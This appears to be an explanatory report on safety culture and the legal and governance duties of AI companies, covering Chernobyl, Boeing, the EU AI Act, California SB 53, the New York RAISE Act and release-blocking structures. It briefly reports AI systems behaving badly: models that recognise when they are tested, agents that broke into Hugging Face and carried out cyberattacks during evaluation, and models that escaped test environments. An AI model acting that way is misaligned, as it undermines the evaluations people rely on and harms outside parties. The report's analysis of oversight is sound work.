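# Safety culture and risk management duties of companies that develop and deploy AI

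## What a safety culture is and why AI companies are asked to have one

A safety culture is the shared habits, incentives and decision rules that determine whether people in an organisation notice danger, report it and act on it when doing so has drawbacks. The idea comes from the nuclear industry. Aviation and medicine adopted it, and regulators and researchers now ask companies that build or use AI to do the same. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls on developers to maintain a healthy "risk culture". Safety researchers disagree about whether a company can deliberately create such a culture, and the answer affects what anyone can reasonably demand of an AI company.

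### From Chernobyl to a definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its summary report on the Chernobyl accident. The accident had wider causes than a broken part or a reckless operator. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes an industry that was always in a hurry. The Politburo wanted reactors built faster, and the industry played down their hazards. On the night of the accident, staff ran a planned safety test many hours late because nearby factories needed the electricity to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift did not recognise the danger that the delay had created.

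The new term had no settled meaning for several years, until the advisory group defined it in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually cited as INSAG-4. The report defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establish that nuclear safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA later widened the definition. The 2016 version, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), covers protection and safety in general and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

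The definition covers both the framework that managers set up and the way staff respond to it. The group expected every reader to object that their organisation already did all this, and replied that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. Because nobody can observe an attitude directly, the group proposed looking for tangible signs of it and offered questions for self-examination instead of a yes/no checklist. It also wanted operators to declare in writing that safety would, if necessary, override production and project schedules, which is the most demanding part for a company with a release date.

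### A management system without the culture

A safety management system is the set of written procedures, roles and records that an organisation uses to manage risk. A company can have an extensive system and still lack a safety culture, and Boeing is the best-documented recent example.

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety management. The panel published its conclusions in February 2024 in the US aviation regulator FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The review drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The panel found that Boeing's written procedures reflected the international and American frameworks for safety management. It also asked for evidence that Boeing was committed to safety above all other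 priorities, as the company claimed, but found no objective evidence of a commitment that matched this description.

Boeing counted how many employees had completed its safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. Many employees doubted that the new system would last. Engineers who approve designs on the regulator's behalf could still face retaliation through their salaries and layoff rankings. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of the 2022 annual incentive award.

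Boeing is an imperfect example because its safety management system was also faulty. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts were missing. Workers had opened the panel without the required paperwork, so no inspector checked it after they closed it. Boeing's system conformed on paper, but the NTSB concluded in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that it had been inadequate during the two years before the accident and had not proactively identified risks. The NTSB also linked the system to safety culture. In *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, it recommended an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and said the findings should be used to develop the management system further.

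### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Organisations rarely become unsafe on purpose, and the usual account of how it happens comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The physical cause was the failure of a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman showed at a televised hearing that cold made the rubber stiff.

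Vaughan wanted to know why people who knew about the seals had let the shuttle fly. She attributed it to what she called the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from the rules because nothing bad has yet followed. Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, although the design did not allow for damage. Engineers and managers examined the damage, judged it tolerable and let the shuttle fly again. They then took each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable, and started the next discussion from the lower standard. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the rockets' design temperature range, but Kroll and colleagues recount that pressures at both NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from determining the decision.

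This process is hard to see from inside because nobody has to break a rule knowingly. For example, an AI company could cut two weeks of testing to one for an urgent release. If no harm followed, one week could become the normal testing period, which the company would then shorten for the next urgent release.

### The habits of high-reliability organisations

Some organisations run hazardous operations for years with few accidents, and researchers call them high-reliability organisations. In Kroll and colleagues' summary of this research, these organisations treat small irregularities and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) as information about the state of the system, a habit known as "preoccupation with failure". The opposite happened with the O-rings. High-reliability organisations also reward maintenance work instead of reserving all the prestige for people who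 build new things.

Another habit is called deference to expertise. When something goes wrong, the person who understands the problem best makes the decision, whatever their rank, so a junior pilot can override a captain. After a failure, these organisations look for what to change in the system before they look for someone to punish. They use this kind of "blameless" review because people who expect punishment keep quiet.

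Staff also keep quiet for smaller reasons. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed steep hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, added that well-meaning managers who offer a bonus for staying free of accidents can teach staff not to report them.

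### Can a company install a culture?

The psychologist James Reason, whose model the Boeing panel used, thought an organisation could engineer a safety culture by identifying its components and assembling them, though only gradually and through persistent practical work. He named five components: reporting, just, flexible, learning and informed cultures. Boeing had adopted the same five in its programme, but the panel found their implementation inadequate and confusing, and employees could not distinguish the terms.

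The sociologist Susan Silbey doubts the whole safety culture approach. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) distinguished three ideas of safety culture: an attitude that causes safe behaviour, an engineered organisation, and something that emerges from what people do together and that nobody fully determines. She criticised the first two, though both had become very popular. In *Talking about safety and culture*, she counted over 2,250 articles that used the term between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before.

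Kroll and colleagues apply her warning to AI. They write that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that one can install, when it comes from an organisation's history and from who holds power in it. Culture can make it legitimate for an employee to object, but the objection will affect the decision only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat this kind of concern as decisive and to accept a short-term loss, so that nobody reopens the question each time. Appointing an official critic does not solve the problem either, and they cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality.

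Manheim, who works on how to audit AI systems, thinks audits, standards and risk analysis can help people who care about safety achieve it. Without that concern, he says, the same tools become box-ticking, and companies avoid regulation or make it useless, as when carmakers cheated on emissions tests. He therefore wants the culture to come first, and he is more hopeful than Silbey that the right routines and real commitment from industry leaders can build it.

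The two sides differ over how far anyone can build a culture on purpose, but they agree that a document or an audit reduces no risk unless people with authority act on what it contains. Neither side has tested this on AI companies. Kroll and colleagues argue from accident investigations, which cannot show how many firms with similar habits escaped harm. Their point about prior agreement is the most usable part of the debate, because an outsider can check whether a company has written down which test result stops a release and who stops it.

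### How AI differs from nuclear power and aviation

One obvious difference is that software developers work quickly, in short cycles, and expect their requirements to change. Their tools keep every version of the code, but developers record their reasons for changing goals in improvised notes, if at all. An investigator who wants to know why a system became dangerous may find a complete record of what changed but almost nothing about who decided to change it or why.

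Measurement is also immature. A benchmark score measures how a model performs under test conditions, but harm depends on how people use the model and what it is connected to. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a consensus report to which more than 100 experts contributed, describe models that can tell when someone is testing them as a growing obstacle to evaluation. Nuclear inspectors do not have to worry that a reactor will behave better during inspections. Bengio and colleagues add that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so staff may struggle to verify the oversight.

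AI systems can cause harm before release, while they are being tested. Tests in other industries have also gone wrong, as at Chernobyl, but AI tests have an unusual reach because they can affect outsiders who have no connection with them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Competition can also weaken safety culture, even in a mature industry like aviation, as Boeing shows. But Manheim argues that airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators share an understanding that work stops when a safety problem appears, and that AI companies lack this understanding. People in AI do not agree on what the main risks are. Unlike pilots, most of them do not live with the consequences of a failure, and rare or future harms give them little to practise through daily checklists.

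Kroll and colleagues think this sort of reasoning can become an excuse. They point out that the technology industry already knows how to put reliability ahead of speed, because it does so to keep its own websites running. Many firms set an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have over a given period, and agree in advance to delay new features once it is used up. Executives can usually override the rule, but the culture deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

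Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has a limit, because an outage costs the company itself money. Where a hazard falls on other people and safety conflicts with the firm's interests, they expect that pressure for safety will have to come from outside the firm, for instance from regulation. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar view from recent experience. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are held accountable when they do not.

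### Who owes the duties, and where they come from

The duties fall on developers and deployers. A developer trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. EU law uses "provider" for whoever places a model or system on the market, which is often the developer. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or service, such as a bank that screens loan applications or a hospital that ranks patients by need. Most companies will only ever be deployers. At the National Academies workshop, Hatim Rahman of Northwestern University observed that many organisations lack the resources to build AI and have to buy it.

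The distinction between developers and deployers matters because each sees a different part of the risk. Kroll and colleagues recall a model that selected high-risk patients for extra care and used past health spending as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed the effect of that choice. A hospital using such a model cannot easily inspect its design, but it can compare the scores with the condition of its own patients. For AI agents, which take actions through software tools with little step-by-step direction, Bengio and colleagues find that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that none of them can ensure safety alone. When responsibility is spread so widely,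 it can fall on the person with the least control over the system, such as a nurse blamed for not catching a chatbot's bad advice.

A company's obligations have three sources:

- A voluntary promise is a commitment that the company chose to make. The usual example is a developer's safety framework, a document stating which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it then does.
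- An AI statute imposes duties written for AI in particular, such as California's requirement that developers of the most capable models report critical safety incidents to the state.
- General law applies to companies whether or not they use AI. It includes negligence, consumer protection, product liability and the duties of company directors.

General law is the easiest source to overlook because it may never mention AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) bases its argument on the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and uses nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity as examples of how industries handle safety-critical risks. One failure can breach duties from all three sources. If a developer ignores a test result that is a reason to stop under its own framework, it has broken its promise. It may also have breached a statute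 that requires it to follow the framework, and an injured person may later use the same test result in court as evidence of negligence.

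## Establishing which AI laws apply and what breaking them costs

A company first has to find out which AI statutes apply to it. This depends mostly on the company's role and revenue, the computing power used to train the model, what people use the system for, and where they build or use it. Most companies will find that the laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) do not apply to them, but that a particular use of AI, such as screening job applicants, creates legal duties.

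### From five facts to a list of duties

The first thing to establish is the company's role, because it can change without anyone intending it. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The American frontier laws apply to fewer companies. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

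Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, once that number exceeds 10^25. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A common approximation of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the states' threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it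 poses no such risk.

The American states place their heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. In Europe, revenue affects the maximum fine but not whether these duties apply.

The rules that apply to deployers depend mostly on how they use the system. The EU AI Act bans some practices and treats other uses as high-risk, including many in employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services. It also requires companies to disclose certain uses, for instance by telling people they are talking to a machine.

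Finally, location affects which laws apply. The EU AI Act applies to companies outside Europe if they put a model or system on the EU market, or if people in the EU use the system's output. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in the state. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has no clause tying coverage to activity in the state, so a developer with no office in California could still be covered.

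Suppose a German bank buys a system that scores loan applicants. The bank is a deployer of a high-risk system in the EU, so it must meet the deployer's duties once they start to apply, however much compute went into the underlying model. Now suppose an American developer with $2 billion in revenue offers the 3 × 10^25 model described above in both New York and France. It would have to meet the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, but none of the duties in the three state frontier laws.

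### The main laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | From what date | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers, with extra duties for systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
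| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Anyone who sells or uses a banned system | 2 February 2025; ban on systems for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, 2 December 2026 | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 99) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 99) |
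| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
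| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses serving the Korean market, with extra duties for high-impact, generative and very large systems | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |
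| China, generative AI measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | Fines under cybersecurity and data laws; suspension of the service |

### Moved dates, gaps and unsettled laws

In July 2026, the EU delayed the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and were delayed by 16 months. For systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the delay is a year. The Act also has a grace period for high-risk systems that were already on the market. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus clarifies its scope. A company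 that wants to rely on the grace period needs proof of when it first sold the system and a record of any later design changes.

The delay does not cover the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. Some companies may therefore deal with the AI Office as well as a national authority.

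California's and New York's frontier AI laws require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. However, the civil penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations therefore has duties under both laws, but those clauses set no fine for breaching them.

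New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois statute expressly bar private citizens from using them to claim damages. California's SB 53 leaves civil penalties to the state's Attorney General but has no such express bar, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. These provisions don't prevent lawsuits under general law, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that their duties add to any others.

Colorado and Connecticut regulate AI by its use, not by model size. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk systems in 2024, then postponed it to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revision. A company that uses AI to hire, lend or insure in Colorado should work from the current statute, not a summary of the 2024 text. Connecticut passed a bipartisan bill on 1 May 2026 with safeguards for AI in employment, consumer systems and platforms for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate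 In Congress's Hands* (2026). Employers there should check the bill's final text and start dates, even if they are not frontier developers.

South Korea's fine is small, and the government announced that it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. Large foreign companies may need to appoint a representative in the country. China has no single AI statute. Its generative AI measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion, and separate rules require labels on AI-generated content. For a company that depends on the Chinese market, an order to suspend the service could cost more than a fine. The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models, so developers there are subject to existing law and sector regulators.

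### How a company's own document becomes binding

The three state laws make a developer's own safety framework legally binding, but they do not set the level of risk at which the developer must stop. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous. The developer decides what to promise on each topic, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not keep those promises.

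Suppose a company commits in its framework to have outside experts test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to release no model before they report. If the company releases a model without the test, it has failed to comply with its own framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million. If it then announces that it fully followed the framework, that false statement is a separate ground for a penalty. The statute would not penalize the company for breaking a voluntary promise with the same wording.

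A developer can change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The text appears to let a company weaken a commitment, release a model under the weaker version and publish the change weeks later. The company must still justify the change publicly, and a change made just before a difficult release will be easy to notice.

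The arrangement also gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vague. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate" than a promise to run a named test before every release. New York's law is slightly stricter. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and its new office can write further rules. In California, the main check is that customers, journalists and researchers can read the framework and compare it with those of other developers. A clear framework is still worth having because staff can only enforce a stopping rule they understand. But it exposes the company to more legal risk than a vague one, and managers should expect their lawyers to raise this.

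SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer tests a model carefully, reports that it found no dangerous capability, and outsiders later find one, the exception should protect the original report. The exception would be much harder to invoke if the developer's staff had warned in writing that the tests were incomplete. It covers only statements, so it does not excuse a developer that sincerely but wrongly believed it was following its framework, or one that failed to report an incident.

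### Signing the EU code or proving compliance another way

The EU reaches a similar result through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool. The AI Act creates the duties, and following the code is one accepted way for providers to show they have met them. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

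A provider that signs the code can demonstrate compliance by following it. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act, but it must design its own evidence and persuade the Commission that the evidence is adequate. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

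The Commission fines providers for breaching the Act, not for breaking the code, and signing the code does not protect them from fines. Article 101 does require the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. In practice, a signatory that departs from the code loses its simplest proof of compliance and leaves the Commission with a public list of what the company committed to do.

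A company with systemic-risk models in both Europe and California is safest keeping one set of commitments and checking it against both regimes. If it describes its testing differently to the European Commission and on its Californian web page, it may have to defend one of the descriptions as a reasonable mistake.

### What the maximum fines amount to

Under Article 101, the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For a provider with €200 million in turnover, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is.

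Under Article 99, which covers high-risk systems and prohibited practices, the ceiling for small firms is the lower of the two figures. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, reports that the Omnibus extended the adjusted fine caps to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat larger than the EU's usual definition of a small business. In the original Act, this relief applied only to fines under Article 99, not to fines on model providers under Article 101. A model provider with €200 million in turnover should therefore plan for a ceiling of €15 million, not €6 million, unless its lawyers find relief in the amended text.

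These are maximum fines, and an actual fine may be lower. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether a fine is proportionate. It can also fine a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model.

The American figures are far lower. For a company that only just counts as large, with $500 million in revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. At that rate, the maximum penalty would be 0.005% of its annual revenue, compared with 3% in Europe.

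In New York, ten violations could cost up to $28 million, because the maximum penalty triples after the first. California's SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a developer skips a promised test and publishes nothing about it for six months, a court might count one violation or several. A House draft from June 2026 was stricter, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Under that draft, a single violation lasting six months could cost up to about $180 million.

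### Do fines of this size deter?

Economists usually compare the gain from breaking a rule with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a developer thinks it has a 50% chance of paying SB 53's maximum fine, the expected cost is $500,000. Delaying a major release by a few days could easily cost a company with $20 billion in revenue more than that. On this reasoning, the fine would deter only breaches that hardly benefit the company. The same calculation with the EU's maximum fine gives €300 million, enough to affect a release decision.

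The legislatures deliberately chose low figures. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York first set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million, then reduced them to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's. Critics can reasonably say that the penalties are now small enough for a large developer to treat as an ordinary business expense.

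However, the fine is only one consequence of a breach. The Attorney General has to bring a civil action to collect it, and that action can put internal test results and emails before a court. Injured people may also sue under general law, where the cap on the fine does not apply to damages. Business customers may question whether to trust a supplier that a state has accused of misleading the public about safety. Regulators also have stronger tools than fines. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and New York forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

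The Californian fine on its own probably changes few decisions at the largest companies. The duty to publish is likely to matter more because it gives outsiders a standard to judge the company by, and the fine mainly makes the publication harder to ignore. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so this judgement rests on incentives rather than observed behaviour. California is also acting outside SB 53. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reported that the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents had carried out.

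### California's plans for stricter rules

In the same week, California published proposals that would go well beyond SB 53. A panel of four experts advised on them after a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main proposals. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards. Independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

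CalMatters adds that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show beforehand that they can shut those systems down. The proposals also cover auditor licensing, faster incident reports and wider whistleblower protection.

None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. If California sets its own standards, a developer could no longer comply with state law just by keeping promises it wrote itself. A developer can test now whether it can shut down its own models, and the test would also show which teams and customers depend on them.

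### The White House Accord and the federal bills

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty under it. But a signatory's statements about it can have legal effects. For example, a large developer could breach SB 53's ban on false statements by falsely claiming that an external auditor had checked its management of catastrophic risk.

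Companies have also lobbied Congress for pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Senate rejected a broad version 99 to 1. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The order put pressure on the states but did not repeal their laws.

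The most serious attempt to limit state AI laws began in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft. It would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use them. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a separate bill on catastrophic risk introduced on 23 July, would require incident reports, risk plans and outside review. Trahan's office said the act would bring the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor.

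Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only state laws that are less strict. Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

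As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces the state frontier laws, and companies should prepare for the New York and Illinois duties that start on 1 January 2027. Waiting for Congress would be risky even for a company that expects a federal law, because stricter state rules would survive if Trahan's version passed. In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows federal rules to replace the state's only if they require independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

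## Deciding who is responsible and who can stop a release

A company has to decide who carries out its duties. The hardest part is deciding who can stop a release, because the people who notice a danger are often junior to the people who promised the launch date. The company should settle this before a dispute starts.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide risk management using the three lines model. Operating teams are responsible for the risks their products create, a separate risk function supports and challenges them, and internal audit checks both and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI developer could apply this structure.

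In Schuett's version, the person leading a research project or product is responsible for its risks. Above them, one executive, such as the chief technology officer, has overall responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting this role between several executives because that dilutes responsibility.

A chief risk officer leads the risk function, which includes legal and compliance staff. Its members write policies, give specialist advice and question the operating teams' judgement. Schuett thinks companies should generally not give this work to their existing technical safety or ethics teams, because those teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility. A developer that does so anyway should tell those teams that risk management is their responsibility and train them for it.

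In this model, internal audit means a permanent unit independent of management, not just any in-house check. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report to it on the size of the risk.

In a 2015 survey covering 166 countries, 75% of internal audit professionals said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that the risk function often lacks the skills or independence to challenge anyone, and that it may see only what the operating teams choose to show it. They also worry that putting several people in charge leaves nobody truly responsible. An AI company's reason to use the model is therefore mainly that it exposes gaps, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is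 handling.

### What the EU code expects

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code for models with systemic risk, follows a similar division. Measure 8.1 sets out four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** a board committee, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research and products manage the risk, and assign parts of it to the managers below them.
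- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work. That person must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, tells the board whether the company's processes are adequate.

The code presumes that a company meets the measure if it fills all four roles in a way that suits its risks. Smaller companies can do less. For example, one board member can take on oversight, and the board can review the processes periodically instead of setting up an audit unit. Under the measure, each company decides who can stop a particular release, so it could fill all four roles without having a reliable way to stop one.

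Measure 8.2 requires the company to give these people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but the safety team cannot rerun a disputed test if the product teams are using all the chips.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers what auditors should examine beyond the models themselves, how much technical information they need, who should employ them and how often they should audit. Outside auditors may be more independent, but using them means sharing secrets with more people. Frequent audits keep up with a fast-moving company but take more of its staff's time.

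### Who can stop a release at five developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against practices from other high-risk industries. For risk governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. Ten of the 12 companies earned at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer and seven for internal audit, the roles that would challenge such a decision. The scores are based on the companies' documents, some of which have since changed, and don't measure what the companies do in practice.

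| Developer | Who can block a release | Who can overrule whom | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Executives; the board's Safety and Security Committee | Executives can reject the internal advisory group's advice; the committee can stop a release that executives want | OpenAI delayed a model in September 2026, but there is no known case of the committee overruling executives |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board oversees both; a trust chooses some of its members | Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, but there is no known case of the board or trust forcing a delay |
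| Google DeepMind | Executives | Unclear whether any internal body can overrule them | No known case of a safety body overruling executives |
| Meta | Senior leadership | The founder controls most shareholder votes | No known case of a safety body overruling executives |
| xAI | Unclear below the top executives | Unclear | No known case of a safety body overruling executives |

OpenAI has the most elaborate structure. Its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews a model's safeguards and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Stelling and colleagues point out that leadership can also decide without the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, recommends removing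 leadership's power to override the group.

The board committee has more power. Peters, a reporter for The Verge, wrote in 2024 that it could delay launches over safety concerns. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California cleared OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to keep the committee under its nonprofit parent. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. He can therefore help stop a release but cannot vote on that board's other decisions.

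That same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). This is good evidence that researchers' concerns can delay an important product, but weaker evidence that the formal structure works, because the chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for a slowdown at the time. Beaumont does not say which body made the decision. The structure would face a harder test if Altman wanted to release a model and the committee did not. The rules may also change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August (eWeek, 2026, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

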